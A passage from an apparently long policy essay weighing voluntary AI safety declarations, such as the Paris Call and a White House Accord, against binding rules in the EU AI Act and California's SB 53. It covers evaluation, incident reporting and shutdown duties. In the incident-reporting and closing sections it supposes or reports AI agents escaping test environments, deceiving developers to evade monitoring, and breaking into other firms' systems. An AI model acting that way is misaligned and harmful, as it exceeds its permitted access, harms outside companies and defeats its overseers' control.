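| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members, as a committee, to check compliance |

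These pledges are still voluntary, but they are far more precise than the September text. In January, anybody will be able to ask Meta for the name of its auditor. The last item is weaker than the others because a company can fulfill it merely by aiming to hold a meeting. The pledges also set no deadline for an auditor to finish, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a report.

It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because otherwise careful firms will lose clients to less careful ones. American financial auditing had this problem because companies choose and pay their own auditors. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord's signatories could agree on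 qualifications for AI auditors at one of their regular meetings, but they would then be setting the rules for the people who audit them.

### Who signed the Paris Call?

For the White House Accord, one page of signatures shows who signed. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has no such agreed record, and the Prime Minister of Canada and Government.nl published versions that differ in both names and wording:

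| | Canadian version | Dutch version |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |
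| Where results are urgent | "transparency, incident reporting and risk management" | "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" |

Canada probably published first. Its page is timestamped 13:40 on 9 November, with no time zone. If that is Ottawa time, it was 19:40 in Paris, and the Élysée published the French version at 20:35. The Dutch page appeared at 11:48 the next morning, Paris time. The French and Dutch texts both include "and verification".

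The reason for the missing words is not publicly known. The order of publication suggests that Canada may have posted a late draft just before the drafters added them. Canadian staff changed the page again at 19:28, almost six hours after first posting it, and the words are still missing. Someone may also have deliberately removed them from the copy Canada used. In arms control, verification means checking whether others are doing what they promised, and some governments and companies have reason to be wary of it.

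The two governments were probably working from separate lists. New endorsements could explain some of the extra names. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to endorsement and "being updated", and Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom may have joined overnight. But the Dutch page gives 9 November as the date everybody on its list signed. Late endorsement also can't explain why Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is on the earlier list but not the later one.

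A treaty's depositary would settle these questions. The depositary is a government or an official, often the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the original, records who has joined and circulates corrections. The Paris Call has no depositary, although France could do the job informally by maintaining one dated list.

The missing words matter little, since verification appears only in a list of priorities that the signatories promise to accelerate. The uncertainty about who signed matters more. Policy makers who signed promised secure channels for whistleblowers. A British AI researcher who wanted to hold the government to that promise could cite the Dutch list of signatories, but an unwilling official could cite the Canadian list in response.

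### What an absence means

In a body that works by consensus, a state counts as adopting a declaration unless it objects. If the declaration is open for signature instead, a state joins only by signing, and observers have to work out whether a state that hasn't signed refused, wasn't invited or has yet to decide.

The United States and Britain attended the Paris summit in February 2025 but publicly refused to sign its statement. Their reasons seem to have been nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance, who spoke at the summit for the United States, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but wanted more practical clarity and more on the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

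The refusals could only send a political message, and British observers disagreed about their government's decision. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that the government was undercutting its credibility as a leader on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision as a sign that ministers would look for more pragmatic solutions.

Later events only partly support the British explanation. If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed the Paris Call, which deals with cyber misuse and loss of control and so comes closer to what Britain had asked for. But in February 2026 Britain had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on governance. The United States endorsed that declaration too, which suggests that Britain cared at least as much about which other countries were signing as about the wording.

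Most of the absences later in 2026 are weak evidence of opposition. Of the countries behind the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on either list for the Paris Call. Germany and Spain are on neither, but they are unlikely to have stopped worrying about frontier models within seven weeks. The Paris text refers to "today's discussions", so leaders who weren't there may have had less opportunity to sign. The United States and China are absent from both texts, which limits what either text can achieve. Even so, the two governments had agreed during Xi's visit in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played this down a few days later, saying that he had not wanted to do anything because America was ahead.

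Among the companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in Washington but are on neither Paris list. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Microsoft joined the Paris Call six weeks later, so a general dislike of safety pledges cannot be why he did not sign. Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended the lunch, but Amazon has signed neither text. It did join the White House commitments of 2023, and not signing the newer declarations does not cancel those commitments.

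## Why choose a declaration over a treaty or a statute?

A government that wants AI developers to test their models could pass a statute, negotiate a treaty, or write a declaration and collect signatures. A declaration gives it the least power to make anyone comply, yet governments repeatedly choose one. Companies rarely make unenforceable agreements with each other. Guzman and Meyer (2010) observe in *International Soft Law* that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign one with its major suppliers, whereas states routinely leave important final agreements in that form.

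The choice between a declaration and a binding treaty or statute sometimes makes little difference because nobody gains by cheating. Twenty-seven states use a non-binding memorandum to standardize how they inspect ships in their ports. AI developers could probably agree on a common form for reporting incidents in the same way, since a company would gain little by insisting on its own. A promise to halt a training run is harder to secure this way, because whoever breaks it may get ahead of those who keep it. Most theories of soft law try to explain why anyone would leave such a promise unenforceable.

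### Easier to agree, easier to leave

The best-known explanation is that soft law is easier to negotiate. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises this argument, which comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Governments bargain long and hard over a treaty because every clause will bind them. Agreement is harder to reach when there are more parties, the facts are uncertain, parliaments have to ratify, the subject is politically charged, or some countries stand to gain much more than others. Nearly all of this applies to a global agreement on AI. If the text doesn't bind, each clause matters less and a government gives up less of its freedom to act, so it has less reason to fight over the terms.

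Abbott and Snidal expect states to prefer soft law while they are still learning about a problem. A government that does not know which AI capabilities will prove dangerous may not want to write a limit into law. It can endorse a provisional rule, watch what happens in other countries and change its mind easily. Scholars who study how states form their interests add that the meetings themselves sometimes change what officials want.

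But the same body of theory predicts that states will choose hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and damaging. Those conditions also fairly describe frontier AI, so the theory doesn't settle the choice between hard and soft law. Drafters have to judge whether their own ignorance or their rivals' temptation to cheat is the bigger problem, and the answer may differ from clause to clause.

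Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states stake their reputations on treaties to make their promises more credible, and use informal agreements when they want to avoid such a visible pledge. Informal agreements also let them act quickly and quietly, without waiting for ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis this way in 1962, and for years the United States kept its promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey secret. AI declarations benefit from the speed, as the Call for Control did, but hardly from the secrecy, because leaders sign them in order to be seen signing.

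Guzman and Meyer doubt that avoiding ratification explains much about why states choose non-binding agreements. Authoritarian governments seldom have a legislature that could stop a treaty, and a British prime minister normally controls Parliament. Even an American president can make some binding agreements without the Senate's consent, and in certain cases need only inform Congress within sixty days. Congress is probably a real obstacle to an AI treaty, though, because one that imposed new duties on American developers would almost certainly need legislation to give it effect, however the president concluded it.

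They also reject the common claim, which Lipson makes, that soft law is formally easier to amend. If a declaration needs everyone's consent, so does a change to it. But departing from a non-binding text has milder consequences, and one powerful state can use this to change a rule for everybody. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states with non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports, long refused civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated its own deal with India without first asking the group. Other members complained, but in September 2008 the group allowed the trade.

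Guzman and Meyer use the term "delegation" for an arrangement in which states in effect let a leader update the rules. They expect states to accept this when they are unsure that today's rules will suit the future, doubt that they could renegotiate them, and one state or a small group is in a position to lead. AI fits well because the United States has most of the leading developers and could change practice across the whole field by changing its own. But it could loosen a rule as easily as tighten it, and the other signatories would have little say.

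### What it costs to punish a breach

Guzman and Meyer's most original argument is that international sanctions usually impose a loss on one side without an equal gain for the other. When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages, and the other party receives the money the company loses. If Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, other countries would trust Russia less, but the United States would not gain the trust Russia lost. Retaliation is even worse, because a government that puts tariffs on the violator's goods also hurts its own importers.

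A treaty raises these costs, which is both its strength and its drawback. Some signatories would keep the promise in any form, so for them the choice does not matter. Others would keep a treaty but break a declaration, and here the treaty pays off. Still others would break both, and then the treaty only makes the damage bigger. In symbols, the parties do better with a treaty when

p × G > q × L

where p is the chance that a treaty would turn a breach into compliance, G is what the parties together gain from that compliance, q is the chance that somebody breaks even a treaty, and L is the extra loss that the parties then suffer because it was a treaty.

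Two governments can reasonably prefer a declaration to a treaty because sanctions for breaking a treaty can leave both of them worse off. But this reasoning counts only what the parties gain. If a dangerous AI model would mostly harm people in countries that took no part in the negotiations, the parties could rationally choose a declaration that is too weak for everyone else. The argument is also weaker against a statute. A fine moves money from a company to the treasury, much as damages move it between companies, so a legislature has less need to worry about sanctions that leave everyone worse off.

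States can sometimes enforce a non-binding text by threatening to stop complying. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Ronald Reagan still promised to observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides kept to them until he abandoned them in 1986. Each side could watch the other's missile silos by satellite, but a government would find it much harder to see whether a rival's laboratory had begun a training run.

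A more speculative argument is that punishment can undermine good faith. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of individual contracts in which people cooperated less willingly once someone could coerce them, and explores whether states behave the same way. Studies of individuals are weak evidence about companies competing for a market worth trillions, but they do suggest that a regulator should be careful with firms that already do more than the law requires.

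### The pacing problem

The case for soft law over a statute depends mostly on speed. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant describes a pacing problem, in which a technology develops and affects society too quickly for governments to protect people by passing laws. AI makes this worse because it cuts across industries and agencies. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marchant points out that many AI risks, from biased algorithms to superintelligence, fell outside any existing regulator's remit. Governments were also reluctant to hold back an industry in which they were competing with each other.

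Marchant calls soft law a "second best" solution and lists its faults: vague wording, little reassurance for the public, and a tendency for the "good guys" to comply while the "bad guys" do not. Its advantages are that people can write it quickly, try several versions at once and apply it across borders.

In January 2019 he also thought it "safe to say" that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster provoked it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024, without such a disaster. Five years may count as "some time", and the forecast has held up better elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that half of the jurisdictions in its sample have no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, but Japan, Switzerland, Kenya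 and several others have no binding law that covers general-purpose models.

The AI Act can support either side. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about eighteen months later, while the Act was still being negotiated. Legislators then added a chapter on such models before they finished. The pacing problem is therefore a strong objection to a statute that fixes technical details for a decade, but a much weaker one to a statute that lets a regulator fill them in and update them. Governments have made little use of that option so far. Of the 101 instruments in the same survey of twenty jurisdictions, only six are binding rules that an agency or minister made under a parent law.

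Adopting a declaration quickly also matters less if nobody follows it. Marchant proposes indirect enforcement, in which organizations with leverage over a developer require it to comply. Leading journals, for example, will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists have followed the field's agreed standards. He suggests that insurers, funders and business partners could do the same for AI. Funders and journals would have more leverage over a university laboratory than over a frontier developer, which does not need grants and can announce a model without a journal. Insurers and large customers are more likely to influence a frontier developer. Marchant expects trouble with any guideline that would cost companies money, such as one against using AI to manipulate people.

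Companies may also follow soft law because they want to avoid formal regulation. Marchant thinks this gives the guidelines for self-driving vehicles, which more than a dozen governments have issued, a chance of working. If so, soft law works best while a legislature is visibly ready to act. Companies would then be complying partly to prevent a statute, which is what critics of soft law object to.

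### Breadth, depth and compliance: an invented example

A drafter usually has to choose between a demanding text that few will join and a mild one that many will. A toy model shows what is at stake. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that

effect = share of frontier development covered × depth × compliance

Depth is a score from 0 to 10 for how much a text would require developers to change. Compliance is the fraction of the promised change they make.

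| Invented text | Share covered | Depth | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict treaty with few parties | 0.15 | 8 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Broad declaration | 0.90 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| The same declaration without the leading developers' states | 0.10 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

In this model, the broad declaration has slightly more effect than the treaty, even though its signatories promise much less and carry out only half of it. The two would be equal if the signatories carried out 40%, or if the treaty's parties covered 19% of frontier development instead of 15%, which one important new member could achieve. Without the leading developers' states, the declaration would have only a ninth of its effect, even with many other signatories.

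Existing texts show the same tension between breadth and depth, though less neatly. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but it was not yet binding, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and lets each party choose how to deal with the private sector. The New Delhi declaration has broad support, including from the United States and China, but almost no depth. The Paris Call is hard to place. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it but the United States and China did not, so its breadth depends on whether one counts companies or states.

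The model oversimplifies by treating depth as one number. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, examines more than 200 global environmental treaties and finds that specific obligations, such as numerical targets, reduced the number of countries that ratified, while monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Offers of financial or technical help raised participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures also raised it. A host who removes an inspection clause to win signatures may therefore gain none, and might do better to offer poorer countries access to computing power or trained evaluators.

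The study has limits as a guide to AI. Bernauer and colleagues could examine only treaties that states had negotiated, and the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. They also counted every ratification equally. Ratifications by forty countries without a frontier developer would count as a large success in their data but add almost nothing to the share covered in the table.

A declaration may not even be shallower than a treaty. Guzman and Meyer agree with the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that a state should be able to get more substance in return for agreeing to leave a text non-binding. This exchange is plausible in a small negotiation, where each side can see what it is getting, but it did not happen in New Delhi.

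Multiplying by the share covered also assumes that risk falls in proportion to that share. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, mild promises from nine tenths of the industry might leave most of the danger in place. Strict rules in a few countries could even push development to countries without them. The model also leaves out timing, although a declaration can take effect the next day and a treaty may wait years for ratification.

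The compliance figure is also hard to interpret. Raustiala points out that a signatory may comply with a rule only because it was already doing what the rule requires. Another may miss an ambitious target and still have changed its behavior a lot. Finally, the three factors are treated as fixed, but signing a declaration might make a later treaty more or less likely. For many critics, this effect matters more than everything in the table.

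### Normative inflation and crying wolf

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, made the fullest case in 2026 that declarations can do harm. He compares them to money. A central bank that prints too much makes each note worth less, and governments that keep issuing principles without enforcing them make each new declaration count for less. He calls this normative inflation. The argument has four premises:

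- Governments and institutions produce declarations much faster than anybody builds the means to enforce them.
- When leaders call a danger urgent and nothing follows, companies and officials learn to expect nothing next time.
- This distrust spreads from weak texts to stronger ones.
- The general public sees all the activity and assumes that someone is in charge, which takes pressure off legislators.

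In Floridi's version of Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf is real every time, and the villagers stay at home because they have learned that nobody will do anything about it.

It is hard to dispute that there are too many unenforced texts, and many are also vague. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, analysed the language of 47 AI governance documents and found growing agreement on safety, fairness and a human-centric approach. They also found that drafters reach some of this agreement by turning actions into nouns. "Ensuring oversight", for example, leaves out who will oversee whom. They conclude that such wording makes the texts harder to enforce. However, their sample is mostly soft law and excludes very long documents such as the EU AI Act, so it cannot show how much better binding rules do.

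The claim that people stop listening has less direct support. Floridi relies on research into false alarms, which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings when nothing happens afterwards. Those studies are about people deciding whether to take shelter from a tornado or act on a security alert. A company's lawyers read a declaration to see what it requires rather than reacting by instinct, and they may ignore an empty one without thinking any less of the next.

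Whether distrust spreads from one declaration to others depends on how easily readers can tell which ones are credible. Floridi concedes that a declaration with credible enforcement keeps its value, and suggests that the market for used cars may be a better comparison than money. Buyers who cannot spot a bad car offer less for all of them. But readers of a declaration can check in a few minutes whether it has deadlines, named parties and a way of reporting progress.

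The public's false confidence is a separate problem from the crying-wolf effect, because it depends on people believing declarations that the crying-wolf effect would lead them to doubt. Floridi reconciles the two by saying that experts and regulated companies become cynical, while the public and many politicians are reassured. This is consistent, but he needs evidence of a different effect in each group, and he measures neither effect.

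Floridi writes that the codes of conduct, advisory councils and ethics boards the digital industry produced between 2004 and 2019 did not change the behaviour of top executives. He belonged to or advised several of these bodies and adds a "mea culpa". In his account, the remedy was European law on data protection, digital markets and AI. This history supports his claim that self-regulation failed, but it gives less support to his claim that it did harm. The empty promises did not stop the EU from legislating, and their failure probably became one of the better arguments for doing so.

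He also draws a parallel with human rights. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway found in 2002 that ratifying a human rights treaty could, under some conditions, be associated with worse conduct, though other scholars contest this result. If she was right, the lesson is about enforcement, since those treaties were binding and still did not ensure better conduct.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing one's conduct. A critic who accuses a company of ethics washing for signing a declaration has to believe that signing brought the company credit, that it required little of the company, that outsiders could not check what the company did afterward, and that the company carried on as before.

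*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that when voluntary commitments carry no penalties, a company can claim to take part and do nothing, do only some of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can verify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that frontier laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria for success and revise the commitments when they like. Even a sincere company that sets its own commitments and judges its own success is unaccountable to the people its models affect.

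It is much harder to show that nothing changed. Compliance figures help only partly, because a company may keep every promise by promising only what it already did. Motives are no easier to establish. Floridi himself observes that a vague declaration looks the same whether its drafters were cynical or could not agree on anything better. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they object that nobody could check a promise than when they guess why a company made it.

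Floridi cites two government schemes as examples of citizens left unprotected in places that had formally adopted AI ethics principles. Both schemes predate those principles, so the principles could hardly have prevented them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients, began in the mid-2010s. Australia published its AI ethics principles in November 2019, when the government was already abandoning the method behind the scheme. The law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, dates from 2014, five years before the OECD's principles. The examples do support Floridi's preference for law, since a Dutch court stopped SyRI by applying the European Convention on Human Rights.

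Defenders of merely verbal commitments usually argue that they give employees, journalists and campaigners something to quote. Floridi accepts that this provides real leverage but denies that it amounts to governance. That seems right, although people with no other protection may still be glad of the leverage.

### Declarations in place of statutes

The most serious charge against declarations is displacement, meaning that a declaration delays or replaces a law. The charge depends on politicians, who have limited time and attention, treating a declaration as progress they can report. Campaigners may also spend months on a drafting panel that they could have spent lobbying for a bill. Displacement is difficult to prove because it requires showing that there would otherwise have been a law.

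Canada's voluntary code for generative AI outlasted the bill it was meant to prepare for. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 and published the code in September 2023 as a bridge until the act took effect. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister's political troubles led to the prorogation of Parliament. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that the government then seemed to be "coalescing around" the code and its other existing tools. The code did not cause the bill's failure, and at most it made it easier for the government not to start again.

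Nanotechnology is similar. Marchant recalls colleagues insisting around 2006 that only hard law could govern it, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. He argues from this that it is unreasonable to wait for legislators. But the facts he gives are also consistent with legislators feeling no hurry because guidelines had filled the gap, or with nanotechnology not needing its own law.

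Shaffer and Pollack show that displacement can be deliberate. Most scholars describe soft law as an alternative or supplement to hard law, but these two argue that states also use it to undermine hard law. A government that dislikes an existing treaty and cannot get it changed may promote a non-binding text elsewhere that makes the treaty's requirements less clear. Shaffer and Pollack expect this most when powerful states disagree and a great deal of money depends on whose rules prevail, as in the long dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. The two now disagree about how far to regulate AI. A voluntary international standard weaker than the AI Act would give companies and governments an argument for softening the Act.

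To judge whether a declaration displaced a statute, it helps to ask whether a bill with real support existed and whether its opponents cited the declaration as a reason to drop it. Many countries, including Kenya, had no such bill for a declaration or guideline to displace.

### Steps and substitutes

Floridi has defended soft law in the past and does not want to abolish it. He distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves in stages towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which replaces enforcement. His model of the iterative kind is European data protection, where decades of non-binding frameworks came before the binding regulation. He admits that data protection had the advantages of a dominant regulator, an event that triggered action and a well-defined subject, which AI lacks internationally. He writes that his argument would fail if someone showed that successive declarations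 had made binding agreements more likely.

Negotiators cannot wait decades to find out which kind they are writing, so Floridi offers four signs to look for in a draft:

- an expiry date or a review
- an explicit plan, with a timetable, for a binding instrument
- specific duties for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting, however slight

A text with none of these is "almost certainly substitutive". He applies that label to the UNESCO Recommendation and the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi. He exempts only the OECD principles, because the OECD already had a system of peer review.

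Some of Floridi's marks are harsh. UNESCO's readiness assessments are at least a slight form of monitoring. At the Seoul summit in 2024, named companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which gave them a specific task and a deadline. The OECD's case also suggests that the signs Floridi looks for matter less than he thinks. Its principles had no timetable for a binding instrument, yet EU legislators drew on them for the AI Act. An organisation's continued work on a text may do more to turn it into law than any of the text's clauses.

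The declarations of late 2026 do somewhat better than New Delhi's. The Paris Call assigns duties by role, and the White House Accord has had deadlines since December. But the Paris Call, the Accord and the Call for Control all lack a timetable for a binding rule. A company that has met all the Accord's deadlines could make a strong case to Congress that no law is needed.

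## What can a binding rule do that a declaration cannot?

Three duties recur in texts on frontier models: independent evaluation, the reporting of serious incidents, and the ability to shut a model down. The Paris Call covers all three but has no legal force. Two binding laws partly cover the same duties. The EU AI Act does so through its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and California does so through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53.

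The Paris Call applies to whoever signs it, whereas the EU AI Act and SB 53 define whom they cover. The Act's strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves most duties for "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer can usually tell from its own records whether these duties apply, without settling what "frontier" means.

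The Act's duties are broad, so the EU has supplemented them with a Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code turns the duties into detailed steps, and companies can choose whether to sign it.

### Independent evaluation

Under the Paris Call, developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate", and they decide when it is. In Government.nl's copy of the text, the signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That could help researchers compare models, but the text does not define "sensitive", so a developer could hold back its most worrying results.

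Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But the testers can all be the provider's own employees.

Signatories to the Code also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, with two exceptions. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. Both exceptions are narrower than "where appropriate", because the company has to point to a comparable model or a failed search.

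SB 53 requires only disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

### Reporting serious incidents

Suppose an AI agent escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The Paris Call's wording would cover this case, even if it counts only as a near miss, because it refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "material precursor signals of serious harm". But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so a developer that kept quiet about the break-in would not have broken this clause.

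Under Article 55, a provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code sets outer limits for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

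The break-in would probably fall under the five-day limit.

California gives developers fifteen days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadlines are exact, but the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in might still count if the model had deceived its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the break-in.

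### Shutting a model down

The Paris Call goes further on shutdown than either law, because it promises shutdown mechanisms that work even during training and internal use. Article 55 contains no such duty. Signatories of the Code commit not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks they find unacceptable, and to restrict or withdraw it where necessary. This commitment assumes that they can stop the model but does not require them to build the means to do so.

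SB 53 has no shutdown duty either, although California's legislature had passed one a year earlier in SB 1047. That bill would have required a developer to be able to shut a model down completely before starting to train it, and later to get an independent audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and legislators left both requirements out of SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and then signed the Paris Call two years later. This only loosely fits the theory that companies will promise more when nobody can enforce it, because OpenAI had mainly objected that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models, and AI agents had broken into other firms' systems in the meantime.

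| Duty | Text | Whom it covers | Trigger | Deadline | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Paris Call | Developers that signed | "Where appropriate" | None | Nobody | None |
| | EU Act and Code | Systemic-risk providers; outside testers only under the Code | A new model, with two exceptions | Before release | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
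| | SB 53 | Large developers; disclosure only | A new frontier model | At deployment | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reporting | Paris Call | Signatories, who "recognize the value" | Serious incidents and warning signs | "Timely" | Nobody | None |
| | EU Act and Code | Systemic-risk providers | A serious incident | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | As above |
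| | SB 53 | All frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours | Emergency Services, Attorney General | $1 million, for large developers only |
| Shutdown | Paris Call | Developers that signed | None given | None | Nobody | None |
| | EU Act and Code | Code signatories, who must not proceed | Unacceptable systemic risk | None fixed | AI Office | As above, for breaches of the Act |
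| | SB 53 | No duty | | | | |

### The complaint about teeth

The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, and the table's columns on checks and penalties support this. Stanciuc, who reported the complaint, also notes that the signatories did not agree on any shared risk limits. A shared limit would be a level of danger at which every developer had to stop. Without one, all the companies that signed could build shutdown mechanisms and never agree on when to use them.

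The missing limit is arguably the worse defect, because a fine would not fix it. A regulator cannot punish a company for failing to stop if no text specifies when it should have stopped. The two laws have much the same gap, since large developers write their own capability thresholds under SB 53 and signatories of the Code define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

President Macron made the case for the Call on the day it was signed. He summarised it in firmer terms than the text uses, saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

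A better defence of the Call is that it can add to existing law. The signatories' promise to comply with officially recognised safety standards includes "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Where an authority has recognised such a standard, a developer that signed has therefore promised an outside evaluation that Article 55 does not require. The governments also "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. So they did not present the Call as a replacement for law, though they set no date for acting on that need.

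### What enforcement adds

The EU's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its main enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an analysis in Lawfare, ranks them "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI". The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets them out in four articles:

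1. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and set a deadline.
2. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request safety measures after an evaluation has raised serious concern. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
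4. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure.

A provider that refuses this "request" can be fined. It has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure, which is much more intrusive than anything in the Paris Call. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and for every level of access that the provider gives its own staff. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are testing. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert and the provider share ownership, management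 or staff, and any contracts between them over at least the previous twelve months. The Paris Call uses the word "independent" but includes no such test.

The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. This would not shut the model down, because the provider could go on running it in its own laboratory, where the shutdown promise in the Paris Call would still apply.

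The size of a fine matters too. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3% is €600 million. If skipping an outside evaluation would save this developer €3 million, even a one in 200 chance of that fine would cancel out the saving. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, which would not cancel out the saving even if the developer were certain to pay. This comparison overstates the difference, because regulators seldom impose the maximum, one course of conduct can involve several violations, and a company caught breaking either law may also lose customers. Still, California's penalty looks small next to the revenue of the companies it is meant to influence.

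Enforcement also protects companies that would have behaved well anyway. A developer that delays a release by a month for outside tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code either. Yet Article 55 applies to both if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU, wherever they trained it. A company that wants to test carefully may therefore prefer a law to a declaration. The protection is incomplete because a rival can stay out of the European market and compete elsewhere.

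In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Marco Pasqua argues that only hard law can forbid abusive uses of AI and give victims a remedy. This is true of law in general, but these two statutes offer victims little remedy. Fines under the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not compensate anybody, and only California's Attorney General can seek the civil penalties in SB 53. A person harmed by a frontier model would usually have to rely on ordinary liability law.

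### The first four months of EU enforcement

The Commission enlarged its enforcement team to prepare for its new powers. It also opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Governments that signed the Paris Call in November promised whistleblowers something similar.

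On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Over the summer, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and three other firms. The two companies had separately told EU officials about this unauthorised cyber activity.

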